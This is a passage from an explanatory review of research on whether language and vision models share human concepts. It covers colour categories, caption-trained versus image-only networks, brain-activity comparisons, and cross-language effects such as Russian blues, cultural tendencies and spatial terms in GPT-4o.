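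D_ij is the distance between colours i and j in the human ratings, D′_kl is the distance between colours k and l in the model's, and Γ_ik is the weight the computer gives to matching colour i with colour k. The researchers then restore the labels and count the colours the computer paired correctly.

The study used 93 colours and ratings from 426 people with normal colour vision. The table compares those ratings with ratings from two OpenAI models and from 257 people with red-green colour blindness, and with distances in two standard colour spaces. Guessing would match about 1% of the colours.

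| Compared with people with normal colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Distances in LAB, a standard colour space, correlate with human judgements almost as well as GPT-4's judgements do, yet the computer could match hardly any of LAB's colours to the human ones. GPT-4 must therefore have done more than calculate distances in such a space. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 can reproduce the fine structure of human colour judgements, but weaker evidence about what can be learned from text, because GPT-4 was also trained on images.

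GPT-3.5, the text-only model, matched 11.8% of the colours, and its mistakes tended to put a colour close to its true position, so it recovered the general layout but not the detail. It is unclear whether images explain the gap between it and GPT-4, which was also a newer and more capable model. Giving a version of GPT-4 actual colour patches instead of codes slightly lowered its score. Kawakita and colleagues point out that their participants came from an English-speaking region and that the models probably learned mostly from English, so a shared language may have contributed to the match. They could not examine GPT-4's embeddings, so the result concerns the model's answers and not necessarily how it represents colour.

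### Naming colours in English and Russian

Marjieh and colleagues also directly tested the boundaries between colour words. They gave the models the hex codes of the 330 survey chips and asked them to choose from 15 colour names, first in English and then in Russian. For comparison, 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers did the same task with the colours themselves.

The researchers measured agreement between the models' colour naming and people's with the adjusted Rand index. The index is based on how often two naming systems agree on whether a pair of chips shares a name, with 0 for chance and 1 for identical systems. In English, GPT-4 scored 0.59, GPT-3.5 0.50 and GPT-3 0.39. The Russian scores were 0.54, 0.50 and 0.35. Two groups of English speakers, one tested online and one in a laboratory, scored about 0.73 against each other, well above any of the models. GPT-4 used turquoise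 more widely than people did, with it as the most frequent name for 46 chips, compared with 15 for English speakers.

GPT-4 changed its colour boundaries with the language. In Russian, it divided the blues into *sinij* (dark blue) and *goluboj* (light blue), as Russian speakers do, but put the boundary in a somewhat different place. *Sinij* was its most common name for 18 colour chips and *goluboj* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for people. It also divided the purples into *fioletovyj* and *lilovyj*.

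A model that has to answer with Russian colour words will produce Russian categories if it knows what the words mean, just as a bilingual person would. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that their experiment supports the idea that language can reshape perception, but it doesn't show that much. To find a label effect, researchers would have to show that the Russian words also change how similar the model judges two blues to be.

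Most other models do worse at naming. Imel and Zaslavsky gave 39 models the colour chips from the World Color Survey, usually as three numbers for red, green and blue, and asked for English colour names. Google's Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came close to English speakers. Many others used a simpler naming system than English, including some with billions of parameters and vast amounts of English in their training data. Two produced naming systems that looked more like those of some small languages in the survey than like English.

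The researchers could follow one model, Olmo 2 32B, through training. Its match with English improved only slightly during the long stage of predicting text, and rose most in the later stage, when developers train a model to follow instructions. The later stage may have taught the model the categories, or it may have taught the model only how to answer the question, using categories already learned from predicting text. The researchers can't tell which from this experiment.

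Images of the colours made little difference here too. They helped the smaller models that could accept them, but did not help the larger ones and sometimes made their answers worse. The format of the numbers mattered much more. All the models did badly when the researchers described the same colours in CIELAB coordinates, even though these track human perception better than red, green and blue (RGB) values. Web pages often show RGB values next to colour names, while CIELAB values are rarer. If a model names a colour correctly in one notation and wrongly in another, it has learned the boundary between "blue" and "green" only for familiar descriptions, which is evidence against its having stable colour boundaries.

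### Inventing colour words

A model that names colours as English speakers do may just be copying them. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore also tested what categories models form when the words are new. They based this test on the experiment in which chains of people learned colour vocabularies from each other.

The researchers began with made-up words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu", assigned to colours at random. They showed a model some examples, describing each colour only as three "features", and asked it to label all 330 chips. A sample of its answers then became the examples for the next round. Over the rounds, naming patterns that are hard for the model to learn should disappear, leaving the kind of system it is biased towards.

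All four models in this experiment moved towards colour-naming systems that are efficient by the standard of the compression theory, and they got close to the theoretical limit in about four rounds. Gemini 2.0 ended with vocabularies that covered roughly the same range of complexity as human languages, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended with simple ones, perhaps because they had trouble handling dozens of examples at once.

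A colour system can be efficient without resembling any human language, so the researchers rotated each final system around the hue circle, as Kay and Regier had done with real languages. Rotation made Gemini's systems clearly less efficient and less like human ones, which suggests that the placement of their boundaries was not arbitrary. The results for the other three models were less conclusive. Gemini had learned from images as well as text, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training on text alone would produce similarly placed boundaries.

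A further test raises doubts about how general the preference is. Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the experiment with circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini did poorly when given the circles as pairs of numbers, and formed compact categories only when given pictures. The researchers suggest that people often write about colours as numbers but hardly ever describe such circles that way. If so, Gemini may have done well on the colours partly because its training data contained similar triples of numbers, even though the prompt never mentioned colour.

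### What text leaves out about other concepts

Colour is unusual among sensory experiences because people have written down precise codes for it. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words, from "flower" to "justice", using existing ratings on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, were not about a particular sense or movement. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a given sense, and five measured how much they experience it through a part of the body, such as the hands or feet.

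GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. The researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no sign that a model did worse.

| Model | Training data | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
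| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models failed on every sensory and movement scale. Training on images seems to help, because GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most related to vision. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of how visual a word is correlated with people's at 0.27, and GPT-4's at 0.76. But Gemini was also trained on images and still failed on all six senses.

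This result may not conflict with the finding that images gave GPT-4 no special advantage with colour, because the tasks were different. Someone can work out how similar two shades of blue are from their colour codes, but there is no such code for how much of a person's experience of a flower comes from seeing it. The researchers also prompted the models to say how people in general would rate a word, so even a good score may reflect knowledge about people rather than a human-like concept.

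Models trained on text do much better at sorting objects into broad groups. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They extracted the items' embeddings from more than 40 models and used an algorithm to cluster them by similarity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clusters matched the human categories at about 0.55 in each model's best layer. The larger version of BERT scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Some of the models were the text halves of CLIP, which had learned from captions matched to images, but older methods that used only text did nearly as well as the large language models.

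The match was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues tested whether "robin" was also closer than "penguin" to "bird" in each model, by correlating such distances with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. Models like these divide everyday objects into categories much as people do, but they lack much of the similarity structure within each category. However, the distance between two words is a crude measure of typicality, and a model might still answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical.

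Shani and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do and lose nuance as a result. Their score rewards clusters whose members lie close together in a model's embeddings. This favours the models, because the clustering program chooses its groups to be close together in those embeddings, and human categories were not formed that way.

Recent models still differ from people on abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments with 21 models, including some of the leading ones, asking them to list the properties of such concepts. People often mention sensations, feelings and social situations. The study found a large and consistent gap between people and models in how they tie abstract concepts to such experience. It also found components related to the senses, inner states and social life inside Google's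 Gemma models. These models may therefore contain some of this knowledge but not use it when listing properties, much like the blind participants who knew the colours of fruit but did not sort by them.

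## Does training on captions change how a vision model groups images?

Researchers can test the effect of captions by training a vision model twice on the same photographs, once with captions and once without, and comparing how the two versions group images. This is the closest machine counterpart to an experiment on linguistic relativity, and it allows a comparison that human studies can't make, because nobody can raise a child without language to see how the child would sort colours. However, most published comparisons use existing models that differ in much more than whether they were trained on captions.

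The original CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million captioned images and went through them 32 times. DINO, a self-supervised model, went through 1.28 million images 300 times without captions or labels, learning by relating altered versions of the same image to each other. If CLIP groups images more like people do, the reason could be the captions or the fact that it saw about 300 times as many different images. A fair comparison has to match the architecture (how the network's layers are arranged), the images and the amount of training.

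In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model and a DINO model from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and 20 passes through the data for each. They then froze both models and trained a simple classifier on each one's embeddings. The table shows how often each classifier was right.

| Task | With captions (CLIP) | Images only (DINO) |
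|---|---|---|
| 1,000 everyday categories (ImageNet) | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Models of car | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Species of bird | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Types of flower | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Captions made almost no difference to everyday categories. They helped a great deal with cars and somewhat with birds, and Liu and colleagues conclude that language helps a model make fine distinctions. The results for flowers don't fit that conclusion. Perhaps people who post a photo of a car usually name the car's model, while people who post a photo of a flower often just write "flower".

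The researchers also looked for pairs of images that one model placed close together and the other far apart. CLIP tended to group pictures by the type of object or by visible writing, and DINO by colours and visual style. The evidence about writing is fairly good, because CLIP separated pictures of different letters and numbers more than DINO did, with an average similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.88. The evidence about visual style is weaker, because the scores for simple patterns such as grids and dots were nearly equal, at 0.50 in CLIP and 0.48 in DINO. The experiment shows that captions change how a model groups images, but Liu and colleagues did not compare either model with human similarity judgements, so it does not show whether captions make the groups more human.

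### Colour categories without colour words

A model can be sensitive to colour without dividing colours as people do. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) looked for human-like divisions in a network trained only to recognise objects in photographs, in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*. They replaced the network's last layer, which chose between 1,000 kinds of object, with one trained to sort pictures of coloured words by colour. They trained the new layer on a few narrow bands of hue, then used it to classify every other hue.

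If the network represented hue as a smooth range, moving the training bands should have moved the borders where it switched from one answer to the next. Most borders stayed roughly in place. The results overlapped by 74% with a simulation of a network with fixed categories, and by 48% with a simulation of one with none. The researchers counted about seven categories. Ten people who did a similar matching task had borders in much the same places, with narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad one for green.

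This network was trained without captions but with object labels, which are words. It never saw the word "banana" spelled out, but its training rewarded it for grouping the photographs that people call bananas. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, treat the same kind of training as a form of language supervision. Learning labels can also create a category boundary by itself. *Categorical Perception* (2020) found this effect in a network trained to tell cats from dogs, though not in its first layers.

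De Vries and colleagues trained a second network on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. It had some stable colour borders, but they did not resemble human ones. So human-like colour categories depend on the task the network is trained to do. But people supplied the labels for both tasks, so this comparison can't show whether a network needs labels to form such categories.

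*Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) compared networks trained with and without captions on an odd-one-out task. Each trial used four images of a coloured shape. Two had the colour being tested, one had a typical colour from one category, such as blue, and one had a typical colour from another, such as green. A simple classifier attached to the network picked the odd one out. If it picked the green shape, that counted as a vote for calling the test colour blue. Votes over all 28 pairs of the eight colour categories determined each colour chip's category. The table shows how many of 209 chips got the same category that people gave them.

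| System | Chips that matched human categories |
|---|---|
| Distance between RGB values, with no network | 68% |
| Better of two object-recognition networks | 76% |
| CLIP, image part only | 89% |
| CLIP, choosing between phrases such as "This is a blue shape" | 95% |

Akbarinia concludes that vision alone accounts for about 80% of human colour categories and that language accounts for the rest. Both parts of this conclusion have problems. Comparing RGB values matched human categories for 68% of the chips, as many as the weaker object-recognition network matched. (The networks did better than RGB when Akbarinia counted only confident answers, since the RGB score dropped to about a third and theirs barely changed.) The networks trained with and without captions also had the same architectures but different training data. The object-recognition networks learned from 1.5 million images and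 CLIP from hundreds of times as many, so the gap between 76% and 89% could come from the extra images rather than the captions.

A second experiment in the same paper is better controlled, because it used 24 networks with the same architecture and the same four million or so images, mostly of indoor scenes, and trained each on a different task. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes matched human colour categories best, with a top score of 82%. Networks trained to estimate depth or find the edges of three-dimensional objects, tasks that need no words, did moderately well. Networks trained to remove noise from a picture or to compress and rebuild it did badly, with a worst score of 16%, close to chance.

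The depth and edge networks are the best evidence that roughly human colour categories can arise without language. They also suggest that the categories arise because colour helps separate an object from its background. But people chose the paint and furniture in those indoor scenes, so the images may reflect some human colour preferences even without labels.

Captions may matter more for the finer structure. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi in which, of 16 networks, only the CLIP models closely reproduced how similar people find 93 colours. *Alignment and Refinement*, a conference abstract by Gokan and Shapiro (2026), compared 21 networks and found that language strengthened faint divisions already present in networks without language, but did not create new colour categories.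 Language also made different networks agree with each other sooner. If this holds up, captions help networks converge on shared categories, much as talking may help people.

Ehab and colleagues studied smaller differences, asking whether the colours people can't tell apart from a given shade are also closest to it in a model. Among 50 models, self-supervised ones generally did best, while caption-trained models ranked both first and near the bottom. But the scores are hard to interpret because even the best, 0.22, is below what chance should produce. The researchers describe sampling 500 colours around each shade, half of which people can't tell apart from it, and taking the 250 that the model placed closest. Choosing 250 at random would give an overlap score of about 0.33.

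### A simulated brain that learns Russian or English

In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026) changed only the colour words, which none of the experiments above did. Their network was much smaller and more artificial, and was built to resemble parts of the human brain.

The network has 12 areas, each with 625 excitatory cells and 625 inhibitory ones. Six areas handle the sound and pronunciation of words, three handle vision and three handle movement, and the connections between them follow those in real brains. The network learns by a version of Hebb's rule, in which a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together and weaker when only one is.

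Training had two phases:

1. The network saw two blues and two greens, 1,000 times each, and separately heard and "babbled" three words. No word went with any colour.
2. The researchers copied the network and trained the copies differently. The English copy got one word for both blues and one for both greens. The Russian copy got a different word for each blue and one word for both greens. Each shade appeared with its word 1,000 times.

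They repeated this with 16 networks and left out three in which the colour representations had merged. The table shows the average distance between each pair of shades in the three visual areas. A larger number means the network represents the two shades more differently.

| Pair | Before words | English copy | Russian copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blues | 7.27 | 7.02 | 7.62 |
| Two greens | 7.18 | 6.76 | 6.75 |

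Shades that shared a word moved closer together and shades with different words moved apart, because activity spread back from the words. In the English copy, light blue activated the cells for "blue", which activated cells that belonged to dark blue, and over many trials the two shades came to share more cells. In the Russian copy, each shade recruited its own cells. Lupyan's label-feedback account describes much the same process, except that here the effect built up during learning and was partly stored in the connections.

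The changes in the visual areas were small, about 5% for the Russian blues and 3% for the English ones. Across ten areas, including those for words, the distance between the blues was 11.93 in the Russian copy and 7.92 in the English one. Much of that difference is unsurprising, because a shade activates its word, and two different words activate different cells.

The simplifications limit what the network can show about colour. Each shade is a set of 22 active cells, and the researchers built the two blues to have about 23% of their cells in common. With no shades between the two blues, the network can't show categorical perception in the usual sense, which requires a range of shades where a boundary could fall. The network also never has to tell two colours apart, so the researchers infer better discrimination from the greater distance. And since a "word" is also a set of active cells,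 a distinctive sound paired with each blue might have had the same effect. Tomasello and colleagues say labels are special, but they did not test a signal that wasn't a word.

The Russian copy of the model reproduced the brain signal that Thierry and colleagues had found in Greek speakers, responding more strongly to a change between blues than to one between greens. However, Martinovic and colleagues did not find that pattern in Russian speakers. The model explains how words could change the way a brain represents colours, but it was mainly checked against a finding that may not be real.

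A more realistic version of the experiment would train two CLIP models on the same photographs, one with English captions and one with Russian, and compare the distances between light and dark blues in each.

### Which objects belong together

Object categories allow comparisons with far more human data. For a large collection called THINGS, people made millions of choices, each time picking the odd one out of three pictures of objects. How often they kept two objects together measures how similar people find them.

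Chen and colleagues tested three networks with the same architecture against such judgements. MoCo, trained on images alone, agreed least with people, ResNet, trained with one-word labels, agreed more, and CLIP, trained with captions, agreed most. In the pairs each network scored as unusually similar, CLIP relied more on meaning and MoCo more on appearance. But their main comparison has the same weakness as Akbarinia's, because it used the original models, which had been trained on different images.

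Networks can learn part of the human grouping without captions. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* found some category structure in networks trained only to tell individual images apart. Things that look alike often belong to the same category, so a network that represents appearance also partly represents category. Photographs also show which things occur together, such as forks and plates. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between how often objects appear together and how similar people judge them to be. In the self-supervised models it tested, the layers that best captured co-occurrence also tended to match human judgements best.

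Broad labels may teach a vision model to group images as people do better than detailed language does. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks to sort images into very broad classes. These networks matched human similarity judgements better than every existing model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINO, even though many of those models had learned from far more images. The broad classes are still human supervision, but they contain much less information than a caption. A caption may train a network to distinguish details, such as the make of a car, that matter little when people decide which things are alike.

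### Predicting activity in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have made similar comparisons with brain scans. They scan people looking at photographs, fit a formula that predicts the activity of each small patch of brain from a model's embedding of the photograph, and test the formula on new photographs. If the predictions are accurate, the model may represent images in a similar way to the brain.

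In *Natural language supervision with a large and diverse dataset builds better models*, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP predicted activity in the brain's higher visual areas better than a network of the same architecture trained on object labels. CLIP explained 79% of the variation in activity in the best-predicted patches. They credited both the captions and the large, varied set of images. Chen and colleagues point out that the advantage shrank when Wang and colleagues compared a CLIP-style model with a self-supervised one trained on the same 15 million images. The remaining advantage was mostly in areas that respond to bodies and faces.

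The body and face areas may be a clue to where captions help, because captions often describe what people are doing. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) compared models with people's judgements of how similar short social videos were. The best language-model embedding of the videos' captions explained 13.4% of the variation in those judgements, slightly more than the 12.4% explained by the best pretrained vision model. Because the human judges differed among themselves, the most a model could be expected to explain was about 21%.

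In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines*, Conwell and colleagues (2024) made controlled comparisons among 224 models and found that training on captions gave little advantage when the training data were matched. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), the models that best fitted human visual cortex were from V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised family that learns from video, but CLIP and a very different image model were also among the best. When such different models score about equally well, the score is a poor guide to which kind of training is more brain-like. The scores may be close because the models share the features that match the brain. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found that the dimensions of a network that best match the brain are those that networks with different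 tasks and training data have in common. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions barely lowered its similarity to the brain.

The strongest result in favour of captions comes from *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models*. Networks trained to turn an image into a language model's embedding of its caption matched brain activity better than many leading models. They learned from far less data than those models, so the amount of data can't explain the better match.

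But a good match with language does not show that language shaped the brain's visual system. The words "hammer" and "hand" are closely related in language because hammers and hands occur together in life, and a visual system could learn that association by seeing them together. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which models trained only on language predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques about as well as vision models did. Macaques have no language, so that match must come from the world the text describes.

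Chen and colleagues therefore scanned 33 stroke patients with damaged connections between vision and language as they looked at pictures. The weaker the connection between the visual object areas and a language region on the left side of the brain, the worse CLIP fitted the patient's visual activity and the better MoCo fitted it. Differences in training data can't explain this pattern, because the study used the same two models for every patient. Strokes rarely damage a single connection, and the result is a correlation among a small group of patients. Still, it is better evidence that language affects human visual processing than any ranking of models is.

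### Adding human categories on purpose

Developers can train vision models directly on human groupings instead of relying on captions to produce them. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) adjusted a large vision model's embeddings until they predicted people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS. They used the adjusted model to pick the odd one out in far more new sets of three photographs than people could have judged, then trained other vision models to give the same answers.

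They tested the models on new human judgements about which of three things was the odd one out. Some sets contained three broadly different things, some contained three things from one category, and some contained two things from one category and one from outside it. The table shows how often the models picked the same odd one out as most people did. Guessing would score 33%.

| Kind of judgement | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
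|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category and outsider | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Models can score higher than people agree with one another because the right answer is the majority's choice, and individuals often depart from it.

Before retraining, a version of DINO, which had learned without captions or labels, did best on images of broadly different things. A network trained on object labels did best on the category boundaries, with 94%. A model trained to match images with captions scored 82% there, and one trained to write captions scored 70%. These models also differed in size and training data, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of captions, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models get human categories from captions. Two versions of Google's Gemini, which had learned from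 vast amounts of text as well as images, did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones.

The largest gains came on broad groupings. One model had placed lizards near some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background, but after the extra training it placed them near other animals. The retrained models also learned new categories better from a single example in 32 of 40 tests, and made fewer mistakes on a set of natural photographs that tend to fool vision models. That improvement doesn't show how the models would handle images designed to fool them.

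## Does a multilingual model hold one set of concepts or one for each language?

Large language models learn from text in dozens of languages, which divide the world differently. Russian writers have to choose between *sinij* (dark blue) and *goluboj* (light blue), while English writers can call both "blue". A model that learns from both languages could form separate colour concepts for each, or it could form one set and learn which words each language uses for them. A single set might follow the divisions of English, which dominates most models' training data, or it might be fine-grained enough to capture the distinctions made in every language.

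### Reading the intermediate steps

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's open Llama-2 models, whose training text was almost 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave a fifth French word, "fleur", for the model to translate. A model normally converts only its last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next word. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to make the same conversion after every earlier layer and see which word was most probable at each stage.

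For about the first half of the layers, no sensible word stood out. Then the English word "flower" became the most likely, although the task was to translate from French to Chinese. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest Llama-2, which has 80 layers, English was typically the most likely language from about layer 41 to layer 70.

Wendler and colleagues think it is too simple to read this as Llama-2 translating into English first. Most of each intermediate representation has no bearing on which word the logit lens picks, so the representation must contain much more than an English word. They describe these representations as containing concepts "biased toward English". Their test words were mostly nouns such as "flower", "snow" and "mountain", chosen because each has a one-word equivalent in both languages. The experiment therefore leaves out concepts that languages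 divide differently.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found the same pattern in ordinary text. When Llama-3 read Chinese Wikipedia, its middle layers were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, did the reverse with English text. In BLOOM, whose training data were more evenly balanced, no language led. The nearest words in BLOOM's middle layers were mostly meaningless symbols, yet a sentence and its translation still had similar representations there. (The test for "similar" was lenient, since a translation only had to be closer than an unrelated sentence.)

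These shared representations also affect what the models write. Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's internal representations of "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's internal state as it continued Spanish or Chinese text. This changed the tone of the continuations about as well as using Spanish or Chinese words did. They also showed an image model patches of pure red, green, blue and black. In some middle layers, the entry in the model's whole vocabulary closest to its representation of the patch was the matching English colour word about a fifth of the time.

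Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude models share features across English, French and Chinese. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The company's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes some circuits that are specific to one language and others that work for any. The general circuits were more prominent in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, so sharing may increase as models improve.

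Models generally seem to share concepts between languages, whatever mix of languages they are trained on. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on different mixtures and found shared representations even in those trained without English or any dominant language. The language that the shared concepts are biased towards depends on the training data, and for most leading models it is English.

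But a model's representations can be close to English words without having English category boundaries. Its representation of *goluboj* (light blue) could be nearer to "blue" than to any other English word and still be far from its representation of dark blue. To test whether the boundaries are English, researchers would have to compare the distance between the two blues when the model reads Russian and when it reads English, which none of these experiments did.

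### Why an answer might change with the language

A model might answer the same question differently in English and Chinese for at least three reasons, which require different tests.

- Different concepts: the model draws a category boundary in a different place or treats different things as alike. The difference should appear even in tasks that don't mention the category's name, and in a model that is fluent in both languages.
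- Different cultural associations: the concept is the same, but people writing in the two languages say different things about it. Mentioning the other culture in the prompt should then change the answer without any change of language.
- Weaker skill: the model understands one language less well. It should make more mistakes in that language on questions with one right answer, and a better model should make fewer.

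### Independent in English, interdependent in Chinese?

The best-known claim about language and culture in models comes from Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*. They gave psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. Each model took each test 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, according to *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026).

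In Chinese, the models chose more heavily overlapping circles to represent a person and their family or colleagues than they did in English. They also attributed people's behaviour more to circumstances and less to personality, and rated it more likely that two fighting kindergarteners would one day become lovers. One test used a valid argument with an absurd conclusion: everything made of plants is healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy. The models were more likely to reject the argument in Chinese and to accept its logic in English.

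In a follow-up experiment, the researchers kept the prompt in English but told GPT-4 that it was an average person born and living in China. Its answers moved close to those it gave in Chinese. Since an English prompt could produce the "Chinese" answers, the result suggests cultural associations rather than separate concepts for each language. The researchers say that the models reproduce cultural patterns in their training text and do not have a culture as people do.

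The effect may not be general. *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) objects that the original tests had only 4 to 12 items each. Asking the same question 100 times shows how consistently a model answers it, but not whether other questions would give the same result. Sun and Wang ran similar tests with 30 to 60 items on eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5, and found no overall effect of language on any of them. A few models responded differently on particular tests, such as ERNIE, which chose different circles in the two languages.

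Sun and Wang could not repeat the study exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their items. They also asked the models to give reasons, which could change the models' answers. In the test about explaining behaviour, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. That instruction probably hid any effect of language, since a very similar one had made GPT-4's English answers resemble its Chinese ones in the original study. The other tests are more informative. They suggest that the prompt's language affects some models' answers to some questions, but not that each model has a Chinese and an English outlook.

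### Causes before effects

Chinese writers mostly put a cause before its effect, while English writers commonly use either order. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models pick up this difference. Its dataset, BICAUSE, contains 400 short causal chains in matching English and Chinese versions, such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads." The model has to say what finally happens if the toaster heats. A reversed version starts with the aroma and works back to the toaster.

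The researchers mainly analysed Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small Chinese model that was about 91% accurate in both languages. They measured its attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. The model gave more weight to subjects and to opening words such as "once" and "if" in Chinese, and to verbs and words such as "then" and "therefore" in English. Reversing the order of cause and effect hurt its performance, especially in Chinese, where it seemed to keep treating the first phrase as the cause.

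Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that models absorb reasoning biases from language. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model was trained on few Chinese sentences in the reversed order and so handles them poorly. That would be a weakness with an unusual sentence pattern rather than a different concept of cause. When the model answered correctly, its internal representations were very similar in both languages and both orders, which also counts against separate concepts. But some of that similarity may come from the shared answer, because a model about to produce "aroma spreads" has to represent the aroma in either language.

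### In front of the ball

Spatial words allow a more direct test of whether a model follows each language's own division or the English one. A ball has no front of its own, so people describing a scene from their own viewpoint have to treat one side as the front, and the convention for which side varies by language. The table shows how speakers usually describe a red ball's position relative to a blue one.

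| Where the viewer sees the red ball | English | Tamil | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer than the blue ball | In front | In front | Behind |
| To the right of the blue ball | Right | Left | Right |

English speakers treat the blue ball as if it were facing them but keep their own left and right. Tamil speakers also treat the ball as facing them, but they reverse left and right, as they would for a person. Hausa speakers, in West Africa, treat the ball as facing the same way they are.

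Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, built a test called COMFORT from computer-generated pictures of objects in different positions. When tested in English, six of the nine models favoured the English convention and the other three had no clear preference. The researchers then tested GPT-4o in 109 languages, using pictures of a basketball near an object such as a car or a chair. They scored how far its answers differed from those expected under each convention, so a lower score means a better fit.

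Even when using Tamil or Hausa words, GPT-4o divided space more as English does than as those languages do. In Tamil, it scored 40.4 against the English convention and 55.2 against the Tamil one, where a lower score means a closer match. In Hausa, the scores were 41.0 against the English convention and 53.0 against the Hausa one.

Weaker skill can't fully explain this result. In a few languages that are scarce in training data, including Konkani, Kurdish and Amharic, GPT-4o's answers were close to random, as one would expect from a model with little skill in those languages. But its answers in Tamil and Hausa consistently followed English. This is better evidence that English shapes the model's concepts than the finding that middle layers are close to English words, because it shows where the model applies "in front of" and "to the left of".

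Even so, GPT-4o may not have been able to use any convention but the English one, whatever the language. When Lee and colleagues asked models in English to take the viewpoint of the car or of another person in the scene, accuracy fell to about chance. Most of the Dutch and Haiǁom children similarly failed when told to use the other group's frame of reference. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and the researchers translated their prompts by machine, so some may have sounded odd to a native speaker. They left out fixed directions such as north and uphill, so the test can't show what a model would do in a language like Tzeltal.

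### A cone in one language and a colour in another

*Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that requires a model to combine languages. For example, a picture shows a red cone and a blue cube, a text says which item goes with the red object and which with the blue one, and a question asks which item goes with the cone. The model has to see that the cone is red and then find the red object's item in the text. The researchers vary the language of the text and of the question but keep the picture and the right answer the same.

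The table shows some results for an open model from the LLaVA family. The margin is the average gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong items. At a margin of 5.45, the right item is about 230 times as likely as the wrong one, and at 2.80 it is about 16 times as likely.

| Text | Question | Correct | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 99.5% | 5.45 |
| English | French | 99.0% | 5.20 |
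| Arabic | Arabic | 97.5% | 4.55 |
| English | Arabic | 94.0% | 3.40 |
| Mandarin | Arabic | 90.0% | 2.80 |

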